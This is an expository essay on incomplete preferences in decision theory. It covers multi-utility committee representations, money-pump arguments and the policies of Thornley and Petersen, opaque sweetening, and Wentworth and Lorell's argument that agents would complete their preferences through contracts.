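The set of prizes must be a compact metric space. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does the set of every amount of money from $0 to $1 million.

In the pizza example, a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom gives each member an expected utility of 1/2. A lottery with a 60% chance of both toppings and a 40% chance of plain cheese gives each member 0.6, so the committee prefers it to the coin toss. Pepperoni for certain gives one member 1 and the other 0, so the committee does not rank it against either lottery.

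The theorem is easiest to understand geometrically, with a finite number of prizes. The difference between two lotteries is a list of changes in probability, such as 10% less cheese and 10% more mushroom. By independence, whether the agent approves of a change depends only on the proportions in this list, not on the starting lottery. If it approves of two changes, it approves of any combination of them. The approved changes therefore form a cone with its tip at the point of no change, and continuity means that the cone includes its edges. Any such cone is the overlap of a collection of half-spaces, each consisting of everything on one side of a flat surface through the tip. Each half-space contains the changes that do not reduce the expected value of some utility function. With complete preferences, the cone is itself a half-space (unless the agent is indifferent between everything), so one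 utility function is enough.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends this result to lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from a given set of outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues found that with uncountably many dimensions, independence and an ordinary continuity axiom do not guarantee a set of utility functions. They added a condition that does guarantee one, but it isn't necessary, and they knew of no non-trivial condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

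Aumann had earlier looked for something less informative, the lottery version of weak utility, which is a single function that gives p a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. He repaired it by assuming either a stronger form of continuity or preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions. In a 2002 draft of their paper, Dubra and his colleagues show that their own axioms always yield such a function. Roughly, one adds up the utility functions in the set, with weights that keep the total finite. If the agent prefers p to q, then p has the higher total. But one cannot recover the agent's preferences from the total, because the total also ranks the options between which the agent has a gap.

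Maximising such a total can also miss options that the committee would accept. In the fruit ticket example at the end of the previous section, every utility function that fits the woman's preferences favours at least one of the two exchanges. But they do not all favour the same one, so a committee of these functions would not agree to either, and she would keep a ticket that no member would have chosen.

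### Should the members agree to a gamble?

The set of utility functions follows from independence, and some philosophers think independence is less plausible for agents with gaps in their preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives the example of a consumer who likes both apples and oranges. She has no preference about whether to gain four apples and lose two oranges, or about whether to gain four oranges and lose two apples. She can toss a coin to decide which exchange to make.

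Suppose one member of her committee counts apples and the other counts oranges. Each expects to gain 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 2 = 1 fruit, so they unanimously accept the coin toss. But whichever way the coin lands, she ends up with something she does not prefer to what she had. This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent who strictly prefers one lottery to another strictly prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle. Lederman shows that for a rich enough set of options with gaps, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence and other plausible axioms, and constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

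If the committee is two people who will each eat their own fruit, accepting the toss seems sensible, since both expect to gain. It is less obvious that averaging will help a single consumer who can't say how apples compare with oranges. So an argument for the representation that works for a real committee may not work for an individual.

### Members with their own beliefs

Wentworth's 2019 construction did not cover uncertainty. He conjectured that an inexploitable system, even a path-dependent one, is equivalent to a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers, each with its own probabilities and utility function. He called this "a wide-open problem".

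Decision theorists had already solved part of this problem. The theorem of Dubra and his colleagues covers lotteries with known probabilities, where the members differ only in their tastes. In 1986, Truman Bewley studied the opposite case, with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane allowed both utilities and probabilities to vary in 1995, and Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni gave further axioms for this case in 2013.

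In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) explains why it is harder to let both beliefs and tastes vary, and solves a version with finitely many states of the world and prizes. When only tastes vary, adding the average of two members to the committee doesn't change any decision. When beliefs vary as well, that average may not be a Bayesian with a single probability distribution and utility function.

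Nau illustrates the problem with an example from Seidenfeld and his colleagues. Suppose there are two states, and a middling prize that lies between a worst prize with utility 0 and a best prize with utility 1. One member gives state 1 a probability of 0.1 and the middling prize a utility of 0.1. The other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. For the prize in state 1, probability times utility is 0.01 for the first member and 0.12 for the second, which averages to 0.065. The average probability of state 1 is 0.2, so the averaged member's utility for the prize in that state must be 0.065/0.2 = 0.325. The same calculation for state 2 gives 0.185/0.8, or about 0.231. The averaged member agrees with every unanimous decision of the other two, but its utility for the prize differs between the states, while each of theirs is the same in both.

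With complete preferences, a standard axiom excludes committee members whose probabilities and utilities cannot be separated, by requiring preferences between prizes to be the same in every state. Nau shows that without completeness, this axiom guarantees only that at least one member has separate probabilities and utilities. The axiom constrains an agent with many gaps in its preferences only weakly, because the agent has few preferences to carry over from one state to another. Nau then strengthens the axiom and obtains a committee whose decisions depend entirely on members with separate probabilities and utilities.

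This answers much of Wentworth's question about what the committee would look like, at least for a finite problem at a single moment. It does not show that an inexploitable system would be such a committee. Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the absence of exploitation, but Nau and the others assume independence, transitivity and continuity. Without completeness, Gustafsson's money pumps do not fully establish these axioms.

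### Are the members real?

One reader of *Why Subagents?* objected that the result seems to depend entirely on the unanimity rule, since the same members can behave quite differently under another rule. In the reader's example, the mushroom-lover can scrape off the pepperoni whenever there are no mushrooms. The diner then goes from pepperoni to cheese, from cheese to mushroom, and from mushroom to both, which is a complete ranking even though neither member's tastes have changed. Majority voting can be worse, since three members with consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Wentworth agreed that the way the members interact matters more than the members, but added that some systems follow something like the unanimity rule without looking like committees. In a market, for example, each trader can veto changes to his own holdings.

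Even when the unanimity rule fits, an agent's preferences may not determine who the members are. Suppose someone has a preference gap between each pair of three flats, X, Y and Z. A committee of two can represent this if one member ranks the flats in some order and the other ranks them in reverse. There are three such committees, depending on which flat is in the middle, and all three produce the same preferences. With lotteries, Dubra and colleagues proved that the set of utility functions is unique, but only up to changes such as rescaling a function or adding a mixture of existing ones. Even a full description of the agent's preferences therefore doesn't determine how many members there are.

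Sometimes the members obviously exist, as when the agent is a coalition whose partners must all agree. In other cases they may be only points of view rather than separate agents. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) traces some gaps to individuals who consider several utility functions reasonable and cannot reach a verdict when these conflict.

Wentworth suggested that his argument gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many competing subagents. He bet that a complete scan of a human brain would show something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one. He may be right, but incomplete preferences are weak evidence for subagents, because one undecided person and a deadlocked committee can have the same gaps in their preferences.

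## Whether incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses

An agent with a preferential gap between two options may choose either, so it can lose money by choosing one now and the other later. Suppose the woman from the previous section owns the Fabergé egg. She has no preference between the egg and her wedding album, even if one of them comes with a dollar more or less. A dealer offers to swap her egg for the album. If she agrees, he will offer to swap them back for $1. She knows about both offers in advance, and neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she has paid $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

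This is the single-souring money pump. In its general form, the agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. The woman's preferences allow her to keep the egg, or to take the album and keep that, so this is not a forcing money pump. If she answered each offer by tossing a fair coin, she would lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doubts that this would work as a way to exploit people, because the dealer may end up having merely traded his album for her egg. But a dealer who valued the two equally wouldn't mind that trade, and would make an average of 25 cents from every customer who tossed coins. That may not show that the customers are irrational, but it could still affect which of them stay in business.

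The woman could protect herself by swapping only for things she strictly prefers. Wentworth's committee works like this, since some member vetoes any swap across a preferential gap. But the rule costs her $1 if the dealer's second offer is to swap the album for the egg plus $1. She refuses the first swap and keeps only the egg, when she could have had the egg and the dollar. This is the single-sweetening case, in which the agent can take A (the egg) or move on to a choice between B (the album) and A+ (the egg plus $1).

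Thinking ahead doesn't help her if she keeps to the rule, because she can foresee that once she had the album, she would not swap it for the egg and a dollar either. The committee could solve the problem by voting on whole plans instead of on each swap. All its members would agree to a plan to make both swaps, since each wants the dollar.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. The woman may still swap her egg for the album, but she won't then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

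He argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from its later choices. Suppose the agent can take A, or turn A down and choose between B and C. The policy can conflict with its preferences only by excluding the option it prefers at the second choice. Suppose it prefers B to C, but the policy excludes B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that reasons backwards would have seen that turning A down could only lead to something worse, and would have taken A.

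In ordinary trading, where the agent can always refuse an offer and keep what it has, the agent needs even less to follow the policy. Suppose the woman has given up the egg for the album, and someone offers her a painting that she prefers to the album. The policy could stop her only if the painting were worse than the egg. But then the album would also be worse than the egg, and she would not have accepted it. So she can follow the policy just by remembering what she has turned down, without knowing what offers will come next.

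The policy is harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose she turns down $10 for a coin toss that pays $30 on heads and gives her a choice between $1 and nothing on tails. If it lands on tails, both options are worse than the $10 she turned down, so the policy, read literally, excludes both. To cover such cases, the policy must have her compare whole plans rather than final results. It also doesn't require her to pursue the extra dollar in the single-sweetening case, because she hasn't turned anything down at the first choice.

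Thornley used this policy to answer the commenter who wanted to establish completeness by swapping unranked goods in whichever direction suits the exploiter. The woman has no preference for or against swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar, so she can refuse. The scheme works only if she accepts every swap she doesn't mind, and her preferences don't require that.

Another commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, where transitivity would require a preference. Offered A or C, the agent might take C, pay a penny to exchange C for B, and pay another to exchange B for A. Thornley replied that an agent that knows about the later offers will see that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, so it will take A at the start.

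A third commenter pointed out, and Thornley accepted, that these replies replace an assumption about preferences with assumptions about knowledge, foresight and keeping to a policy. The commenter added that an agent with one gap in its preferences is still almost an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that with many gaps its behaviour may be quite different from an expected-utility maximiser's.

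### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether an agent avoids losses also depends on how it plans. Recall the woman from an earlier section who has a 2/3 chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. She would like to plan to refuse the exploiter's $1 million if she gets there, but she knows that she will then prefer the million. The exploiter will withdraw his offer in advance for a small fee. Decision theorists distinguish three ways in which she might choose:

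- Naive choice means following the plan that looks best now, without asking whether one will stick to it. She declines to pay the fee because she plans to refuse the million, and then she takes the million.
- Sophisticated choice means planning around one's predicted later choices. She foresees that she would take the million, so she pays the fee.
- Resolute choice means keeping to the plan first chosen. She declines to pay the fee, and later refuses the million.

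Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, looks for a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from avoidable losses, whichever way they choose. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available one. It then eliminates any option that it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until no such options remain.

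Suppose a man prefers a flat to a caravan, is indifferent between the caravan and a houseboat, and has a preferential gap between the flat and the houseboat. A simpler rule would let him choose any option unless he prefers another available one, so he could choose the houseboat. Strong Maximality eliminates the caravan and then the houseboat, leaving the flat.

The man's preferences are not transitive, because he weakly prefers the flat to the caravan and the caravan to the houseboat, but not the flat to the houseboat. They do satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, which requires that if a chain of weak preferences runs from one option to another, the agent does not strictly prefer the last option to the first. Bradley showed that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality always to leave the agent an option to choose.

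Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans and adds a way of breaking ties. An agent may follow a plan if:

1. the plan passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available, and
2. no other plan that passes was more choiceworthy earlier.

In the single-sweetening case, condition 1 rules out keeping the egg, because a plan that ends with the egg plus a dollar is better. In the single-souring case, once the woman has the album, condition 1 allows her either to keep it or to pay a dollar to get the egg back. Of these two outcomes, only the album was worth planning for at the start, since she could have kept the egg for free, so condition 2 rules out buying back the egg and she keeps the album.

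The rule also gives a sensible answer for the $10 and the coin toss. If she prefers the toss to the $10, then "toss the coin, and take the $1 if it lands on tails" was an acceptable plan from the start, and taking the $1 after tails completes it.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they only permit, including missed gains. The table lists his first six propositions, on avoidable losses, for agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent.

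| Proposition | Way of choosing | Rule | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic: each choice treated as the last | Strong Maximality | The agent knows what each choice leads to | No forcing money pump works, but other money pumps may |
| 2 | Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | The agent knows what each choice leads to | A plan is acceptable at the start exactly when the rest of it is acceptable later |
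| 3 | Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events, whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Same as 2 |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | General | The agent may still suffer an avoidable loss |
| 5 | Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | The agent knows what each choice leads to | The final outcome passes Strong Maximality among all those available at the start |
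| 6 | Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chance events, whose probabilities may depend on the agent's later plans | Same as 2 |

Resolute agents need no separate proposition, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another when they adopted it.

Proposition 4 fails to protect the agent because sophisticated choice works backwards, comparing only the options available at each point. The album and the egg minus a dollar are both acceptable when they are the only options. When the free egg is also available, the album is still acceptable but the egg minus a dollar is not. An agent that compares only the remaining pair cannot take the free egg into account.

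Propositions 3 and 6 both assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, and that it values a plan involving chance by averaging over what the plan leads to in each case. Only Proposition 6 applies in unusual situations where the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it. For example, a predictor might decide whether to put money in a transparent box by guessing what the agent will do after looking inside.

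### Does it matter what she turned down?

This protection violates decision-tree separability. Suppose two women both have the album and could swap it for the egg minus a dollar. One gave up the egg for the album a minute ago, and the other inherited the album. Under Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, only the woman who inherited the album is allowed to make the swap, although both have the same preferences and the same options.

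Gustafsson uses separability to build a forcing money pump against incomplete preferences. He first argues that it is irrational for a woman facing the single-souring pump to give up her egg. If she swaps the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, she pays for something she could have kept for free, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. By separability it can't be the second, because only the album and the egg minus a dollar matter by then, and she prefers neither to the other. The first swap must therefore be irrational, even if she goes on to keep the album, since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later.

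The general lesson he draws is to be cautious. If moving on might lead to a worse version of what you can have now, and can't lead to anything you prefer to it, you should take what you can have now. To exploit this caution, the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the woman accepts one:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the meeting.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg and end the meeting.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
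4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But suppose she reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she might accept or refuse. At the third, she can have the album for free, while refusing might lead her to pay $1 for it and can't lead to anything she prefers to it. So she would take the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So if she is cautious, she accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep the egg.

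An agent following Thornley's policy does not need to be cautious. After refusing to pay $1 for the egg, she will not pay $2 for it, and after refusing the album for free, she will not pay for it. She can turn down all four offers without acting against her preferences.

Gustafsson thinks she has no reason to follow such a policy, because options she has turned down are sunk costs. When she is choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer get the free egg. He adds that if she did make both swaps, she should regret the first, in which she gave up something she prefers to what she ended up with.

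But the usual mistake with sunk costs is to act against one's present preferences, like someone who sits through a terrible film because she paid for the ticket. The woman with the album has no such preference to act against, so she loses nothing by basing her decision on the past. For the same reason, his main objection to resolute choice, that it requires choosing what one disprefers, doesn't apply to her. His remaining reply is that if she doesn't prefer the album, it isn't irrational for her to give it up. That shows only that rationality doesn't require the policy, not that anything is wrong with following it.

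Suppose the woman always follows a particular rule for breaking ties, and so is certain that she would keep the album. He still considers it irrational for her to swap the egg for it, since his argument makes no use of her beliefs about what she will do. He acknowledges that this is puzzling. Whether the swap is rational may be debatable, but it would not lose her any money.

Separability therefore constrains an artificial or evolved agent only if something about the agent makes it a constraint. The objection in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* is strongest here, because an agent with a little memory can avoid these pumps without ever overriding a preference. There is no obvious reason why selection would disfavor an agent for using that memory.

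Some agents lack this memory, however. Suppose a firm has two clerks who don't share records. One swaps the firm's egg for an album, and the other pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg. Neither trade goes against the firm's preferences, but the firm has lost a dollar. An animal or program that keeps no record of what it turned down is in the same position. It could protect itself by always choosing the album over the egg, but then it would be acting as if its preferences were complete.

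Missed gains are harder to avoid than losses because the agent needs foresight as well as memory. In the single-sweetening case, the agent must know about the extra dollar in advance to collect it. Thornley can reasonably say that missing the dollar out of ignorance shows no defect in the agent's preferences, but a competitor that happened to accept the first swap would still be a dollar richer.

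### Opaque sweetening

Agents with gaps can also face a difficult choice between gambles, even when there is only one choice to make. Suppose someone has a gap between apples and oranges, which an extra 10 cents doesn't close. A fair coin will decide what she gets, and she can choose between two tickets:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | apple | orange |
| Sweetened | orange and 10 cents | apple and 10 cents |

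Caspar Hare discussed this kind of case, known as opaque sweetening, in "Take the Sugar" (2010). The sweetened ticket gives her the same chance of each fruit as the plain ticket, plus 10 cents. But whichever way the coin lands, she will not prefer what it gives her to what the plain ticket would have given her.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, describe this as a conflict between two principles. Under Stochastic Dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give you something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. This favours the sweetened ticket. Under Statewise Maximality, you need not prefer one gamble to another if you can be sure you won't prefer its result to the other's. This allows her to take the plain ticket.

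The sets of utility functions from the previous section support Stochastic Dominance. Each function in the set values the plain ticket at the average of its utilities for an apple and an orange. Adding 10 cents to both fruits raises that average, whatever those utilities are, so every function ranks the sweetened ticket higher. But this assumes that each function should value a ticket at its average utility, which a defender of the plain ticket may dispute.

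One argument for Statewise Maximality is that the agent may defer to her better-informed self. She knows that she won't prefer the sweetened ticket's result once she has seen the coin, so she need not prefer the ticket now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that this kind of deference doesn't work in general. Suppose one ticket pays an extra 10 cents on heads and another pays it on tails. She knows that she won't be indifferent between their results after the toss, but she should be indifferent between the tickets before it.

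Another argument is that the point of choosing well is to get outcomes one prefers, and the sweetened ticket can't deliver one. A natural way to make this precise is to ignore any case in which neither result is preferred, and to judge the gambles by the cases that remain. But this produces cycles. Consider three gambles on a die:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | apple and 10 cents | orange | apple |
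| Second | apple | apple and 10 cents | orange |
| Third | orange | apple | apple and 10 cents |

The first gamble beats the second on a 1 or 2, and there is a gap on every other roll. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first.

Francis and Gustafsson think it is better to look at what the agent cares about in the outcomes. In their example, someone has a preferential gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays more, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. If a coin decides her career, swapping which side leads to which career makes no overall difference to fulfilment or pay. Adding a dollar to both salaries raises her pay, so she has a reason to choose the sweetened gamble and no reason against it.

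They also give a more formal argument, which relies on transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. This principle says that when two gambles give the same result in some cases, one can ignore those cases in comparing them. Suppose poison is a third possible outcome. If one side of a coin gives an apple and the other gives poison, the woman surely doesn't care which side is which. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now consider four more gambles on a die:

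| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | apple | orange | poison |
| G2 | poison | orange | apple |
| G3 | orange | poison | apple |
| G4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap of poison and one of the fruits. Ignoring the column that stays the same, she is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give poison on a 5 or 6, so she can ignore those rolls too. The two gambles then differ only in which side gives the apple and which gives the orange, and she must be indifferent between these arrangements. She is therefore indifferent between the plain ticket and the same ticket with its sides reversed. The sweetened ticket is better than the reversed one however the coin lands, so it is also better than the plain one.

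The argument shows how much someone must give up to defend the plain ticket, but it won't persuade everyone. The Sure-Thing Principle is closely related to independence, which Lederman's theory drops to keep Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, using the example of a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. This gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly could prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results. This seems reasonable, although the example relies on averaging, as the committee does.

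The case for the sweetened ticket is much simpler for an agent that makes such choices repeatedly. If the woman chose a ticket every day for a year, she could expect to eat about the same number of apples and oranges either way, but the sweetened tickets would also give her $36.50.

If she has a gap between the tickets, a dealer can even use them to run the single-souring pump. She starts with the sweetened ticket, swaps it for the plain one, and then swaps that for a plain ticket with the sides reversed. However the coin lands, she gets 10 cents less than her original ticket would have paid. Under Thornley's policy, she would not make the second swap, because she has already turned down a better ticket. But she could still choose the plain ticket every day and miss out on the $36.50.

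## Whether agents would complete their own preferences

An agent can avoid every money pump and still have something to gain by filling the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) represented incomplete preferences by a committee that needs unanimous agreement, and argued that such a committee need not follow a dominated strategy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, later persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts. If the members can trade away their vetoes, they can all expect to do better, and the committee ends up acting like a single utility maximiser.

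Wentworth and Soares did not pursue the idea for more than a year. Then Thornley suggested building AI systems with deliberately incomplete preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote up Soares's argument as *Why Not Subagents?*. They presented it as a sketch and hoped somebody else would make it rigorous.

### A deal about pizza

The committee in their example consists of the authors, John and David, who have to share a pizza. These are their utilities:

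| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza, and either can veto an offer to swap it for another. John would veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom when both would rather have pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they agree to give up these two vetoes. The pair then acts as if it ranked the pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

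Whether this is a good deal for both of them depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they have a 0.2 chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 0.8 chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. They get only one offer. The table shows their chances of ending up with each pizza, and their expected utilities, under three policies.

| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
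|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Accept every swap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Always swap mushroom for anchovy, but swap anchovy for pepperoni with probability 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If they accept every swap, David loses, because he makes his concession four times as often as John makes his. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by putting a random draw in the contract. With probability 1/4 David gives up his veto, and otherwise he keeps it. Both then expect to gain.

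Other probabilities would also work. David gains as long as his chance of giving up the veto is below 1/2, and John gains as long as it is above 1/8. But 1/4 leaves their chance of anchovy at 0.8, so the only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. They can therefore agree to it without knowing how much David likes anchovy.

However, the contract benefits both of them only in expectation. In a fifth of cases they swap mushroom for anchovy, so David gains 2 and John loses 1. In another fifth they swap anchovy for pepperoni, so John gains 2 and David loses 1. In the rest the contract makes no difference. They never end up with a pizza that both prefer to the one they would have had without the contract.

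An expected gain is a good enough reason for two people who will each eat half the pizza to sign the contract. It is less clearly a good enough reason for one person with the same gaps in her preferences. She should want the contract if she accepts Stochastic Dominance, the principle that favoured the sweetened fruit ticket in the previous section, but she doesn't necessarily have reason to if she rejects that principle.

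### From three options to a utility function

The general argument concerns strong incompleteness, where an agent prefers B to A and does not rank C against either. Wentworth and Lorell assume a finite set of options and an agent that accepts a swap only if it prefers what it would get. The agent can adopt a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p increases how often the agent ends up with C, and raising q decreases it. The aim is to find values of p and q that leave this frequency unchanged.

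To find them, we first set both probabilities to 1. If the agent then gets C less often than it originally did, we keep p at 1 and lower q. When q reaches 0, the agent gets C more often than it originally did, because it acquires C and never gives it up. The frequency changes continuously, so by the intermediate value theorem some value of q restores the original frequency. If the agent instead gets C more often at the start, we keep q at 1 and lower p. Either way, some of the agent's chance of A has turned into a chance of B.

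In the pizza example, C is anchovy. Its frequency is 0.2 when both probabilities are 1 and rises to 1 as q falls to 0, passing its original value of 0.8 when q is 1/4.

The argument works only if both swaps might be offered. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to give John in return for John's concession. Wentworth acknowledged in the comments that in such cases the agent has no reason to complete its preferences.

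After the draw, a utility function can represent the pair's preferences whether or not David has lost his veto. If he has lost it, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he has kept it, they still don't rank pepperoni against anchovy, but they prefer both to mushroom, so the function can give both the same number. Preferences without strong incompleteness always sort the options into ranked groups like this, as explained in an earlier section.

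A committee with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore always find another deal, so the deals run out only when the committee has a utility function. If its preferences have many gaps, the members may disagree about which deal to make. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as a bargaining problem, and say the committee would be left with a dominated arrangement only if bargaining broke down. But bargaining sometimes breaks down even between people who would all gain from an agreement.

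### When the deal fails

The contract also has to be enforceable. John agreed to give up his veto, but once he has a mushroom pizza and someone offers him anchovy, he would like the veto back. In the comments, one reader imagined two castaways and a boat that can rescue only one of them. They might both be better off agreeing to toss a coin than fighting, but the loser will have little reason to honour the agreement. A single person with gaps in her preferences can keep to the plan more easily, because she doesn't prefer mushroom to anchovy and so wouldn't be acting against any preference.

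Wentworth and Lorell point out that different beliefs may also prevent a deal. Suppose David still thinks they have a 20% chance of starting with mushroom, but John thinks it is 60%. John now wants David's chance of giving up his veto to be more than three quarters of John's, while David wants it to be less than half of John's, so no contract of this kind satisfies both. But their disagreement also lets them bet. If David pays John when they start with mushroom, and John pays David when they start with anchovy, each expects to profit. Each is also paid when he may have to accept a pizza he likes less.

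A pizza may also be valuable for what it can be swapped for. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who want to exchange sausage for mushroom, John and David should both be happy to get a mushroom pizza. Its value falls as the evening goes on, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract that fixes a ranking of pizzas would soon be out of date, so they would need to agree on a policy for each situation.

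The example avoids this complication by making John and David short-sighted. They judge each offer only by the pizza it gives them, even though they signed the contract for pizzas they would get later. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent for a single agent, but reply that it makes sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets the agent's preferences in advance.

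### Planning instead of contracting

Thornley replied under the post that the argument shows only that a short-sighted veto rule is dominated. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent considers whole series of trades. It rejects a series if another available one is at least as good according to every member's utility function and better according to at least one, and it may choose freely among the rest. If John and David know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule forbids them from keeping the mushroom pizza, and they need no contract.

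He presented this as a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can follow the Caprice Rule, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

This is a strong objection to the idea that agents will complete their own preferences, but selection may still favour a competitor that happened to get what the agent missed. Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that training might make this hard to avoid.

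He added that a designer might gain nothing by completing the agent's preferences unless some offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between an egg and an album. Half the time, it can take the egg or move on to a choice between the album and the egg plus $1. The other half of the time, it can take the album or move on to a choice between the egg and the album plus $1. Whichever item the designer makes the agent prefer, half the time the agent will take that item immediately and miss the chance to get the same item plus $1.

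Thornley is right about how often the agent chooses badly but leaves out how often it gets the dollar. If it tosses a fair coin at every choice, it gets the dollar a quarter of the time. If the designer made it toss a coin only between the plain items and take the dollar whenever it is on offer, it would get the dollar half the time, with the same overall chances of an egg or an album. But it would then be treating the egg and the album as equally good, so it would no longer have a gap between them.

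In response to the Caprice Rule, Wentworth argued that looking ahead isn't enough, because an agent also has to know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they may have no idea whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley replied that they can estimate the chances and treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery.

An agent need not prefer such a lottery to what it already has. In Thornley's example, someone with no preference between careers as an accountant and a musician is offered a gamble that gives her a small chance of being an accountant with an extra $1 in salary, and otherwise makes her a musician. She can reasonably have no preference between the gamble and being an accountant for certain, so refusing the gamble isn't a mistake.

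But uncertainty doesn't always make refusing acceptable. In the example with the 0.2 and 0.8 chances, John and David don't know which offer they will get, yet refusing every swap is still worse for both than the policy with the random draw. If the Caprice Rule applies to policies that include random draws, it rules out refusing every swap, so a committee that plans well ends up with the kind of policy a contract would have given it.

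### Does following a plan create a preference?

The policies that survive in the pizza example always accept at least one of the two swaps. Each is also a policy that a single utility maximiser might follow. For the policy with the random draw, doubling David's utilities and adding John's gives mushroom 4 and both anchovy and pepperoni 7. An agent with these utilities would always swap mushroom for anchovy, and would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni.

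If the committee's members have the same beliefs, can randomise, and have finitely many policies to randomise between, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Randomising also resolves an awkward case from an earlier section, in which a woman kept a fruit ticket that no member of her committee would have chosen. Tossing a coin between the two exchanges gives her the same chance of each fruit as her original ticket, plus a chance of a larger one, so every member prefers the coin toss.

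The weighted sum doesn't determine the policy, though. With the utilities above, always swapping anchovy for pepperoni gives the same weighted sum as swapping a quarter of the time, but it leaves David worse off than having no contract. A single cent would be enough to make an agent that maximizes the sum always swap. So the contract has to specify the random draw as well as the weights.

Wentworth suspected that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences a little at a time, whenever the agent has to choose. Trammelling is the process by which an agent with incomplete preferences comes to act as if they were complete. Thornley agreed that the rule tends to make preferences more complete, but added that the agent would have to face a sufficiently wide range of choices before they were fully complete, which might take a very long time or never happen.

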